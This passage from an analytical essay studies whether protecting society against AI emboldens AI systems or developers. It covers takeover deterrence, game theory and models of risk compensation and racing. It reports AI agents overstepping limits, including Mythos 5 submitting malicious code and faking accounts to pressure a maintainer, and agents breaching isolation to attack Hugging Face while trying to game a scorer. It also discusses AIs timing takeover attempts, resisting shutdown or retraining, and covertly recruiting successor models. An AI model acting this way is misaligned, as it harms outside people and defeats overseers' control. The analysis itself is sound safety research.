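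Provoking an early takeover attempt could go wrong in two ways. First, the AI might have overestimated its later chances. If its developers would almost certainly have found and fixed the problem within a year, the true chance of a later takeover might have been 2%, and provoking an attempt with a 10% chance of success would make takeover much more likely. Second, even a failed attempt could kill a great many people. Both are reasons to put defences in place quickly instead of announcing them years ahead, though a programme large enough to matter would be hard to hide.

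### Waiting for better odds

An AI deterred by hardening may wait until it is more capable. If it expects a 40% chance of success in two years, it won't act today on a lower chance. Until then it has a strong reason to behave well, so it may look just like an AI that doesn't need deterring, and its developers may conclude that its goals are fine. Cold War governments had an easier problem, because satellites could photograph the Soviet Union's missile silos even while it was deterred.

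Hardening of this kind gains time, and it has to improve as the AI does. The time is valuable if developers use it to find out what goals their systems actually have.

However, most AI systems can't count on being around in two years. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to replace even partly misaligned systems, because one whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. If an AI has an even chance of lasting until its opportunity comes, a 40% chance of succeeding then amounts to only 20% now. Frequent replacement therefore makes waiting less attractive and might make a system hurry.

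A system could get around this by recruiting its successors. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July break-in, imagines agents that set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw newer and more capable models into it, and try to align them with the group's interests. The goals would then outlast the original model.

### If each side expects the other to attack

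So far the AI has been the only player. Salib and Goldstein model a game between "humans" and "AIs" in which each can attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, and for humans it includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are the same for both sides:

| A player's payoff if it | Other side attacks | Other side ignores it |
|---|---|---|
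| attacks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| ignores the other | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even without misunderstanding or panic. The result depends only on how the payoffs are ranked, and that ranking rests partly on the assumption that attackers have the advantage.

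Hardening is meant to change that assumption. Suppose it cut the AI's payoff from attacking peaceful humans from 5,000 to 2,500 (a figure that isn't in the article). The AI would now prefer peace, as long as it expected humans to be peaceful too. But the humans' payoffs haven't changed, so they still do better by attacking. The AI can work this out, so it fights back, which gets it 1,000 instead of the 0 it would get for doing nothing. In this model, protecting people isn't enough to produce peace, because they still want to switch the AI off.

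Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more valuable by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, for example, and both would gain. Over years, such trades could be worth more than anything either side could seize. They think a bare right not to be switched off would do much less to keep the peace, because it benefits the AI only by making people worse off, and people couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew stronger. In the decision rule, trade raises *W* and hardening lowers *p*. The two could work together, since an AI that gains a lot from trade and is unlikely to win a fight has little reason to start one.

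The result depends on the prisoner's dilemma being the right game. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model the situation as an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace if it trusts the other to keep it. Hardening would look better in that game, because reducing the gains from a surprise attack makes trust safer. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. In their model, ordinary maintenance, such as replacing a faulty model, also counts as an all-out attack, which is fair only if the AI cares a great deal about its present goals surviving.

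### Would any defence matter against a superintelligence?

Everything above assumes that people can change *p*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI development, think this is false for the systems that matter most. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, humanity has "essentially already lost". They think a system able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last moment. They also don't expect weaker systems to give warning through proportionately smaller disasters, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

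If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, *p* is close to 1 with or without patched software and air filters. Hardening would be useless against such a system but wouldn't embolden it, because the AI wasn't holding back before and the filters don't protect it from anything. They also expect any disaster that people survive to come from a much less capable AI, and hardening could still save lives against that kind of AI.

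In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes the idea that defence is hopeless. He is replying to a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worst ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

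Buterin then describes the defences such a world could have. Better air filtering and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Instant testing, which would tell infected people to stay at home, might cut it by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission eighteenfold, which Buterin thinks would stop even measles from spreading. In computing, he expects defenders to win eventually, because developers with good bug-finding AI can find flaws before they release their code. He concedes that this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts.

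The defences can work without guaranteeing a human victory. Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. An AI that runs most of the economy, for example, has a lot to lose from a botched attack. *W* is high in this case, so deterrence needs the least hardening.

Buterin's argument requires that local authorities control physical security, that the AI can't hack all their defences at once, and that it hasn't persuaded people that defence is unnecessary. Most importantly, the AI's rivals must not be far behind it, and Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo pressed this point in a comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a forum copy of the essay. He said he would agree about the medical defences if an aligned superintelligence were competing with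 the misaligned ones, but asked what happens if there isn't one. Another commenter added that AIs would be designing the defences and could deliberately design them badly.

The disagreement is largely about how big the gap in capability will be. Hardening is most likely to succeed while several systems of similar strength exist and at least some of them work for the defenders. The decision rule applies only during that period, which may be short, and nobody can say in advance when it will end.

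### What AI agents did in 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 give some evidence about whether today's agents weigh stakes and whether they act as one party. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

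During the attack, Mythos 5 had reasoned that the maintainer was a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained its actions. They replayed the incident in simulation and edited the summary that the model used as a record of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. It mostly stopped only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

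The model was therefore not very sensitive to the stakes for the victim. But deterrence depends on the stakes for the attacker, and the edits didn't threaten the model or make the attack harder. A further test by Järviniemi and colleagues is more relevant to denial. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. When it held back, it usually gave a practical reason, such as being unable to open an email account. Some newer models mostly said that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. Ordinary obstacles thus stopped some attacks that Mythos 5 might otherwise have carried out, although they seem to have blocked it more than persuaded it that attacking wasn't worthwhile.

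In the second incident, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments so that the group could learn something.

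Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, arguing that copies with identical goals could coordinate. The break-in makes that more plausible, since agents organised themselves within days without being asked to cooperate. They were still closer to a coalition than to one decision-maker. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined in, and METR describes one that saw the plan as malicious and refused.

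Their motive also had little in common with Cold War strategy. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they didn't rely on those answers because they thought an automated scorer would check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, so a defence the agents had only imagined led them from an easy way of cheating to a much more dangerous one. The decision rule leaves out this possibility because it allows the AI only to attack or wait.

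This is still not provocation in the nuclear sense. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR's explanation doesn't involve fear of what people might do to them. Mythos 5 similarly seems to have been trying to finish its exercise. A Soviet leader contemplating war knew that the United States was real, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 reached whatever conclusion let it continue, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to strike first.

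Current models may still be capable of strategy. Salib and Goldstein point to CICERO, an AI that beat the average human at the board game Diplomacy, partly by making alliances and then breaking them. Tests may also miss long-term planning, because several recent models often suspect that researchers are testing their alignment. Cotra thinks the July agents weren't trying hard to be sneaky or plan for the long term, but could easily have done both if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. In August 2026, she expected that within six months frontier agents would be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company.

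## When would protection lead an AI developer to take more risk?

Companies decide how capable to make their AI systems and how widely to release them. If the rest of society becomes better protected, a company might release a more dangerous system, even if none of its systems plans an attack. The effect is easiest to see with a developer with no competitors, because it can go as slowly as it likes.

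Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a gain in safety by taking more risk, which offsets some or all of the gain. The usual example is a 1975 study in which Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) works out what would follow if an AI company behaved in the same way.

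### Trammell's model of safety work

The model has three quantities:

- *C* is the capability deployed, which covers both how powerful the AI is and how widely people use it.
- *S* is the amount of safety work, meaning work that makes the AI itself less likely to cause a catastrophe.
- *k* is the value to the developer of life without the AI, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as zero.

People outside the company do the safety work first, and the company then chooses *C*. The AI either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. If everyone survives, the company gets *C* + *k*. Its expected payoff is therefore

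exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small addition to *C* raises the company's payoff from surviving in proportion to 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of surviving in proportion to 1/*S*. The company keeps adding capability until these are equal, which gives its best choice:

C = S − k

(If *S* is smaller than *k*, the company deploys nothing dangerous and survival is certain.)

Suppose *k* = 1 and *S* = 2. The company chooses *C* = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If safety work, *S*, then doubles to 4 and the company changes nothing, survival rises to 78%. But the company's best choice is now *C* = 3, which lowers survival to 47%. The extra safety work has made a catastrophe more likely, even though the company understood the risks perfectly. The company's own expected payoff has risen from 1.2 to 1.9.

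This happens because *k* is positive. When *S* doubles, the company wants *C* + *k* to double too. Since *k* is fixed, *C* must more than double. The risk depends on the ratio of *C* to *S*, so it rises. If *k* were zero, *C* would exactly double and the chance of survival would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. Safety work would raise the chance of survival only if the company thought life without AI was worse than the catastrophe. Trammell considers a positive *k* more typical.

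The company may also take a while to respond. Until it does, the 78% figure holds, and a few years of lower risk are valuable. Trammell adds that some safety work should cause less risk compensation. The formula assumes that safety work helps most with the most powerful systems, which encourages the company to deploy them. Work that made only medium-sized systems safer would give the company a reason to stay with those.

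### The ceiling on capability

In the model so far, the company can always gain by deploying more AI. That is unrealistic, if only because more AI costs more money. At any given time, there is some level of deployment that a company wouldn't exceed even if it were certain of survival. Suppose that this ceiling is *C* = 3, and that *k* is still 1.

| Safety work (*S*) | Best *C*, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Best *C*, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
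|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |

With the ceiling, the chance of survival falls while the company uses the additional safety to deploy more, then rises once it has nothing more to deploy. At *S* = 6 the chance is only back to its level at *S* = 2, and it takes 12 units of safety work to reach 78%.

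Aviation followed a similar path. Trammell notes that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore led to more crashes by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

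The amount of compensation depends on how far fear of harm is holding the company back. At *S* = 2 the company deploys only 1 unit out of a possible 3, so safety work could lead it to deploy much more. At *S* = 4 fear no longer holds it back, so further safety work would not increase deployment. Trammell thinks this explains why evidence of risk compensation seems especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Drivers can often win by going slightly faster, and fear of a crash is a large part of what stops them.

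Trammell acknowledges that the switch from full compensation to none is too abrupt to be realistic. Real companies would probably respond a little even near the ceiling.

### From safety work to hardening

Unlike the safety work in Trammell's model, hardening reduces the harm from an AI accident without making the accident less likely. If an accident cuts off the power, for example, fewer patients die in a hospital that has a generator. The harm may also fall mostly on people outside the company developing the AI, whereas the company in Trammell's model loses everything in a catastrophe.

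A second illustration, which isn't Trammell's, includes both differences. A developer chooses a speed *x*, where 1 is the fastest it can go. Its gains rise in proportion to its speed, but the expected damage rises with the square of the speed. *D* is the scale of the damage and *a* is the share of it that the developer bears, so the developer maximises

x − aDx²/2

while the expected harm to everyone is *Dx*²/2. The developer's best speed is 1/(*aD*), or full speed if that comes to more than 1. Hardening lowers *D*. Here is what happens when it cuts *D* from 10 to 5:

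| Share of harm borne (*a*) | Speed before | Speed after | Expected harm before | Expected harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The developer that bears only 5% of the harm is already at full speed, so hardening halves the expected harm. The developer that bears half of the harm has been moving at a fifth of full speed. Hardening leads it to double its speed, which multiplies the damage by four. Hardening then removes only half of that damage, so the expected harm doubles. Protection therefore emboldens careful developers who bear the harm the most, and has no such effect on developers already at full speed. The careful developer's expected harm after speeding up (0.4) is still much lower than the reckless developer's after hardening (2.5).

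Enough hardening reduces harm in every case, because no developer can exceed full speed. But the more careful the developer was at the start, the more hardening this takes. The developer in the bottom row causes less harm than it originally did only if *D* falls below 0.4, which means preventing 96% of the damage. For the developer in the middle row, preventing 75% is enough. The share of damage that can remain is the square of the developer's original speed. The bottom row resembles Powell's finding that a missile defence must be nearly flawless before it makes an attack less likely.

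More expected harm can be worthwhile if the gains are large enough. If we count the developer's gains as gains to society, speeding up in the bottom row adds 0.2 to both the gains and the harm, which cancel out. In the middle row, it adds 0.5 to the gains and 1.25 to the harm, so society is worse off. A developer that bore all of the harm would speed up only as far as was worthwhile for society as a whole. The worst case is therefore a developer that bears enough of the harm to hold back, but too little to take full account of it.

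In *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe an all-or-nothing version of this, which they call the "dangerous valley problem", and apply it to alignment. A badly aligned system is too risky for its developer to release, and a very well aligned one is safe enough for everybody. Releasing a system between these two can benefit the developer but be bad for society, so a partial improvement in alignment can do harm.

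Hardening could produce the same valley, with partial protection leaving society worse off than either no protection or much stronger protection. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer 10 but carry a 15% chance of an accident that costs society 1,000, a tenth of which the developer would bear. The developer's expected loss is 15, so it doesn't release the system. If hardening halves the damage, the developer's expected loss falls to 7.5 and it releases the system, which raises society's expected loss from zero to 75. If hardening instead cut the damage to 50, the developer would still release the system, but society's expected loss would be only 7.5, less than the developer's gain.

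Guest and colleagues add that the valley also applies to regulators and anyone else who influences the decision. A regulator that trusts the country's defences might approve a system it would otherwise have refused.

### How much of the harm does a developer bear?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, finds that developers bear only some of the potential costs of the risks they create. Nobody has a reliable figure for this share, *a*. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) offers one way to think about it, using a model of a single firm deciding how much AI to deploy when hackers might break in. If others lose *e* dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the firm's share of the harm is 1/(1 + *e*). A share of 5% would mean that others lose $19 for each dollar the firm loses. In the model, a firm can deploy less AI than it would without the danger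 and still deploy more than is good for society. This is the situation in the middle row of the speed table, where hardening does the most harm.

Even a small share may make a developer careful if the catastrophe is large, because the developer's speed depends on *a* multiplied by *D*. With *a* = 0.05 and *D* = 10, the developer goes at full speed, but with *D* = 100 it slows to a fifth of that. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, the catastrophe falls on the developers as well as everyone else. A company might thus be careless about fraud, whose victims are mostly strangers, but cautious about a pandemic that could kill its own staff. Protection against pandemics might then embolden the company more than protection against fraud, which would have little effect.

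Whether a developer takes more risk also depends on whose losses the protection reduces. Of the 10 units of damage in the bottom row of the speed table, 5 fall on the developer and 5 on other people. If hardening removed the 5 that fall on other people, the developer's own losses would not change, so it would keep to its old speed and expected harm would drop from 0.2 to 0.1. If somebody instead promised to cover all of the developer's losses, the damage would still be 10 units, but the developer would bear none of it, so it would go to full speed and expected harm would rise from 0.2 to 5. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises a similar concern that companies that are themselves protected may take excessive risks, though it describes the evidence as mixed.

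In practice, protecting other people usually protects the developer a little too. Fewer injured patients means fewer lawsuits, less bad publicity and less pressure for new laws. The developer's leaders may also care about the patients, and so count some of the harm to them as their own. That concern makes the developer more careful, but it also means that hospital generators, by reducing the harm to patients, can lead it to take more risk.

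### The developer and the protected leader

A developer weighs risk much as the national leader does in Powell's model. A lower *D* can lead the developer to take more risk, just as a missile defence can lead the leader to take more. In either case, a catastrophe can become more likely even if the decision-maker is not misinformed.

A leader in a nuclear crisis doesn't want a war, but the risk of one might make the rival give way. Without that risk, the leader would lose the means of winning. An AI developer, by contrast, gains nothing from a catastrophe or from other people's fear of one. It wants what the AI can do and would gladly have it without the danger.

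This makes the developer's conduct morally closer to negligence than to a threat. That does little to excuse it, since the people the developer endangers haven't agreed to the risk and may get few of the benefits. A government can at least claim to be taking the risk on its citizens' behalf.

A rule limiting the risk a developer takes wouldn't make it lose a contest with an enemy, as such a rule might for a government, although a developer with competitors may see this differently. Trammell suggests combining safety work with a legal limit on *C*. If the limit were *C* = 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival by the full amount, from 61% to 78%. Road safety offers a precedent, since Bernardi and colleagues credit speed limits, along with safety campaigns and more careful pedestrians, for the fall in British pedestrian deaths. Guest and colleagues propose licences for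 developing or releasing risky models, partly because a government's interests may be closer to the public's than a company's are.

Making developers pay for more of the harm they cause would also work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term "priced liability wedge" for how much unchecked risks affect a company's own profits, and lists insurance requirements, legal enforcement, disclosure rules and damage to reputation as ways to raise it. In the speed illustration, if a government doubled *a* whenever hardening halved *D*, the developer's incentives would not change. The careful developer would stay at a speed of 0.2, and expected harm would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

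### Was there any restraint to lose?

When Trammell published the model, one reader commented that it applies only if fear of harm is holding developers back substantially, and that this wasn't happening in 2024. The reader thought it might never happen if companies pressed ahead until they either triumphed or destroyed everything. Safety work would then be beneficial as usual, because developers would have no restraint for it to weaken.

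Trammell largely agreed about 2024, when even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, but thought there was a good chance that this would change. If a company could build a system that promised utopia but carried a large risk of disaster, it would have much more to gain by going further and also much more reason to hesitate.

In the model, this amounts to raising the ceiling. With *S* = 12 and a ceiling of 3, the company is already deploying all it can, and more safety work makes everyone safer. If new technology raises the ceiling to 20, the company's best choice becomes *C* = 11, which is 9 units below the ceiling. The chance of survival drops from 78% to 40%, and further safety work lowers it slightly. A measure that is purely helpful one year can therefore lead a developer to take more risk a few years later.

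Both sides of this exchange use "restraint" narrowly, to mean slowing down for the sake of safety. A company that releases little because it is short of chips or customers isn't restrained in this sense, and protection wouldn't embolden it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls this kind of restraint "capability restraint" and distinguishes it from progress in making systems safe and from the ability to judge how risky they are. Trammell's model shows how progress on safety can reduce restraint. Developers have moved towards restraint since 2024, at least in what they say. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support.

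### Protection that the developer misjudges

Developers, like national leaders, respond to the protection they believe they have. The careful developer from the speed table has *a* = 0.5 and *D* = 10. If it wrongly believes that hardening has halved the damage, it doubles its speed although the potential damage is unchanged, and expected harm rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If hardening has halved the damage but the developer hasn't noticed, expected harm falls to 0.1. If hardening has halved the damage and the developer knows it, expected harm is 0.4. A developer already at full speed would stay at that speed in all three cases.

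Trammell shows that overconfidence doesn't always make compensation worse. Suppose *k* = 1, there is no ceiling, and the company always thinks twice as much safety work has been done as really has. It deploys far too much from the start, so the chance of survival is only 22% at *S* = 2. Doubling the safety work lowers this to 17%, a smaller drop than the fall from 61% to 47% for a well-informed company.

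The effect is larger when the company overestimates how much each addition helps. If the company believes that risk depends on the square of *S*, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 lowers survival from 22% to 2%. If it believes that risk depends only on the square root of *S*, survival falls only from 81% to 78%.

Developers could easily misjudge how well hardening works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against harm from AI, so a company's estimate of *D* may be mostly a guess. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security if it succeeds on existing systems and then fails on more capable ones. Hardening could do the same if, for example, a bank's defences stopped every attack by this year's models and its managers assumed they would also stop attacks by next year's.

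Successful protection can also hide the danger. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face break-in, compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible warning signs lead companies and governments to do more about safety, which reduces the warning signs, and then they do less. The post is about work on AI systems, but hardening could have a similar effect. If backup systems contain every small accident and nobody outside the control room hears of it, a developer may conclude that its AI systems are harmless. Reporting near misses would help, because the developer could then see what its systems had almost done.

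*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises Hedlund's review of risk compensation, which found the effect in some settings and not in others. Hedlund says it depends on how visible the safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. An AI developer with no competitors has plenty of control and usually a motive. The people hardening society can more easily influence how visible the protection is and how effective it seems.

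Trammell therefore recommends work that lowers risk by more than developers realise, but doubts that anyone could do safety work in secret, because a developer has to know about a technique to use it. Hardening doesn't have this problem, since a water company, for example, can install manual pumps without telling any AI developer. But defences discourage attackers, human or AI, only if the attackers know about them, and developers can probably find out anything that criminals or a misaligned AI can.

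## How does a race between developers change the effect of protection?

A developer with no competitors can lower its risk by slowing down, and the only drawback is that its gains come later. In a race, a developer that slows down may also lose the market to a rival, and it remains exposed to any catastrophe the rival's system causes. Suppose that each of two developers has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it hurries and a 2% chance if it is careful. If both hurry, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. If only one hurries, the chance is still about 12%, and the careful developer has probably lost the race.

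This example involves a shared hazard, a danger that one developer creates for every developer and the public. A private risk harms only the developer that takes it, as when a faulty product ruins the company that sold it. If the risk in the example were private, the careful developer would cut its own danger from 10% to 2% whatever its rival did. Hardening mainly reduces shared hazards, as when air filters protect the staff of every AI company, no matter whose system helped cause an outbreak.

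Economists and political scientists have built several models of races between developers, but none of those discussed here has a separate variable for hardening. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* comes closest, because its measure of safety can represent how well prepared institutions are as well as progress in alignment research. In the other models, safety comes from work on the AI itself, so any conclusion about hardening drawn from them is an inference.

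### When developers spend a safety gain on performance

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled the tradeoff between safety and performance, and Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive web app. The model's central curve shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A breakthrough in alignment shifts the curve, so that a system with the same performance is safer. But each company can then accept more risk to beat its rivals, and Modeling Cooperation explains that this can cancel the whole safety gain.

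A closely related model helps to explain why. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe a contest in which a disaster costs every competitor, so the hazard is shared. Here is a stripped-down version with two developers. (The simplifications and numbers aren't theirs.) Each developer chooses a performance level *p* and wins with a probability equal to its share of the total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are *A*/*p*, where *A* is the state of safety research. The winner gets 1, but a disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer *d*. If *q* is a developer's chance of winning and *σ* is the chance that neither causes a disaster, its expected payoff is

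σ(q + d) − d

Higher performance raises *q* and lowers *σ*. For two identical developers, these effects balance when

A/p = 1 + 4d

The right-hand side doesn't contain *A*, so better safety research doesn't change the odds of avoiding disaster that the developers settle on. Those odds depend on how much a disaster would harm them, and the developers use better safety research to get more performance at the same odds. If *d* = 1, each developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 5 to 1, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 31%. If *A* doubles, both developers double their performance, and the chance stays at 31%.

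This stops when the developers reach a level of performance that they can't exceed. Suppose that the limit is 2:

| Safety research (*A*) | Performance, no limit | Chance of disaster, no limit | Performance, limit of 2 | Chance of disaster, limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 31% | 1 | 31% |
| 10 | 2 | 31% | 2 | 31% |
| 20 | 4 | 31% | 2 | 17% |
| 40 | 8 | 31% | 2 | 9% |

Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern: small safety gains don't reduce risk, but larger ones do once companies reach a "performance boundary". Companies that care little about safety may already be at the boundary, in which case any improvement makes them safer. The boundary could also move if safety work helps researchers invent more powerful systems. The ceiling in Trammell's single-developer model works similarly, although risk rises there before it falls. Risk can also rise first in the racing model,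 but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

In the stripped-down model, the effect of hardening depends on how it works and whom it protects. If it stopped some accidents from growing into disasters, it would act like an increase in *A*, and the developers would use up the gain by taking more risk until they reached the limit. If it reduced the harm each disaster did to them, it would lower *d*. Halving *d* from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of a disaster from 31% to 44%, but a developer's expected loss from disasters still falls, from 0.31 to 0.22. If hardening protected only other people, *d* and the developers' behaviour would stay the same, as in the single-developer case.

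### When a safer technology tempts rivals to deploy it

Safety gains can do more harm when developers have been holding back a technology because it is too dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a new technology, and note that technology companies face similar pressures. Each competitor has one of three levels of knowledge and has a chance of advancing in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment is safe at the highest level of knowledge. A disaster lowers both competitors' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, or "enmity", which is less than 1.

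In one of their examples, *e* is 0.3 and one competitor is a level ahead. Their behaviour depends on the chance of disaster each time a competitor deploys its most powerful version:

| Chance of disaster per attempt | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Most powerful version | Most powerful version | Most powerful version |
| About 17% to 20% | Weaker version | Waits | Most powerful version |
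| Above about 20% | Waits | Waits | Weaker version |

(Stafford and colleagues use the least dangerous outcome where several are possible.) Safety research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both competitors to deploy their most powerful versions at once, making the race more likely to end in disaster. If the risk were already below 17%, reducing it further would help, because both sides would already be deploying their most powerful versions. Higher enmity raises these thresholds. Bitter rivals deploy more dangerous versions anyway, so making the technology safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

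Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one, depending on the laggard. If losing would be very bad for the laggard and its existing technology has a decent chance of winning, it may deploy that technology at once. In one set of their figures, each attempt then carries an 11% risk of disaster, compared with 1% once the laggard catches up and can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A close race is safer in this case. But a laggard with little chance of winning, or little to lose, waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. Hardening seems more likely to tempt a laggard that is waiting than one that has already decided to gamble.

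Stafford and colleagues also tried a version with private risk, in which a disaster harms mainly the competitor that caused it, and both results held. So the prize alone can make safety gains backfire. When the risk is shared, a competitor may also deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

### Could protection turn restraint into racing?

So far, each developer has chosen a level of performance or a moment to deploy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to each other. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. A safety threshold rises at a speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger unless a firm is above the threshold. While the more advanced firm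 is above it, both face a hazard *λ*, the rate at which a disaster might strike and permanently end their profits. The hazard can grow as that firm gets further above the threshold, but the results are easiest to follow if it is constant.

The firms can race at top speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as the safety threshold. Profits grow faster if both race than if both pace, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When this difference exceeds *λ*, racing is worth the danger and pacing can't last. A firm whose rival will race regardless would lose more by slowing down, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Racing by both firms can therefore last until *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. When *λ* is between the two values, the firms might race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

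Perpetual racing can thus last when danger is low but not when it is high. Firms that pace along the threshold run no risk, while firms that race forever under a constant hazard will almost certainly meet disaster eventually. Hardening could move firms from pacing to racing. For example, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, and time measured in periods in which a firm at top speed gains one unit of capability, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If *λ* is 1.2, perpetual racing can't last. Hardening that prevented two-thirds of the disasters would lower *λ* to 0.4, and then pacing couldn't last. After five periods of racing at that level, the chance that a disaster had occurred would be 86%.

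This is the closest AI counterpart to the nuclear argument. The firms had been avoiding a disaster, and protection makes it likely. Between the cutoffs, protection also acts as something like a provocation, since a firm might race only because it expects protection to make its rival race. But hardening protects both rivals at once, unlike a missile shield.

Yet the same model also gives a reason to expect the opposite. If hardening made the safety threshold rise faster, firms that paced would give up less speed, and both cutoffs would fall. The next table compares the two effects, starting from a hazard of 0.8:

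| Effect of hardening | Hazard | Speed of safety | Cutoffs | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Halves the hazard | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing |
| Makes safety advance faster | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing |

Hardening would favour pacing if defences kept improving, so that society could safely absorb more capable AI every year, but it would favour racing if it made disaster somewhat less likely whenever firms got ahead of safety. Real hardening probably does some of both, and nobody has estimated how much of each.

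In this model, the firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so hardening that protected only the public would again not change their behaviour. Firms that cared about the public's losses would find it easier to pace themselves.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain between the two cutoffs. In this range, pacing may last only if each firm learns of the other's progress quickly, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last no matter how long each firm takes to learn of the other's progress. If hardening moved firms into the middle range, outside evaluators who reported on unreleased models could help preserve pacing.

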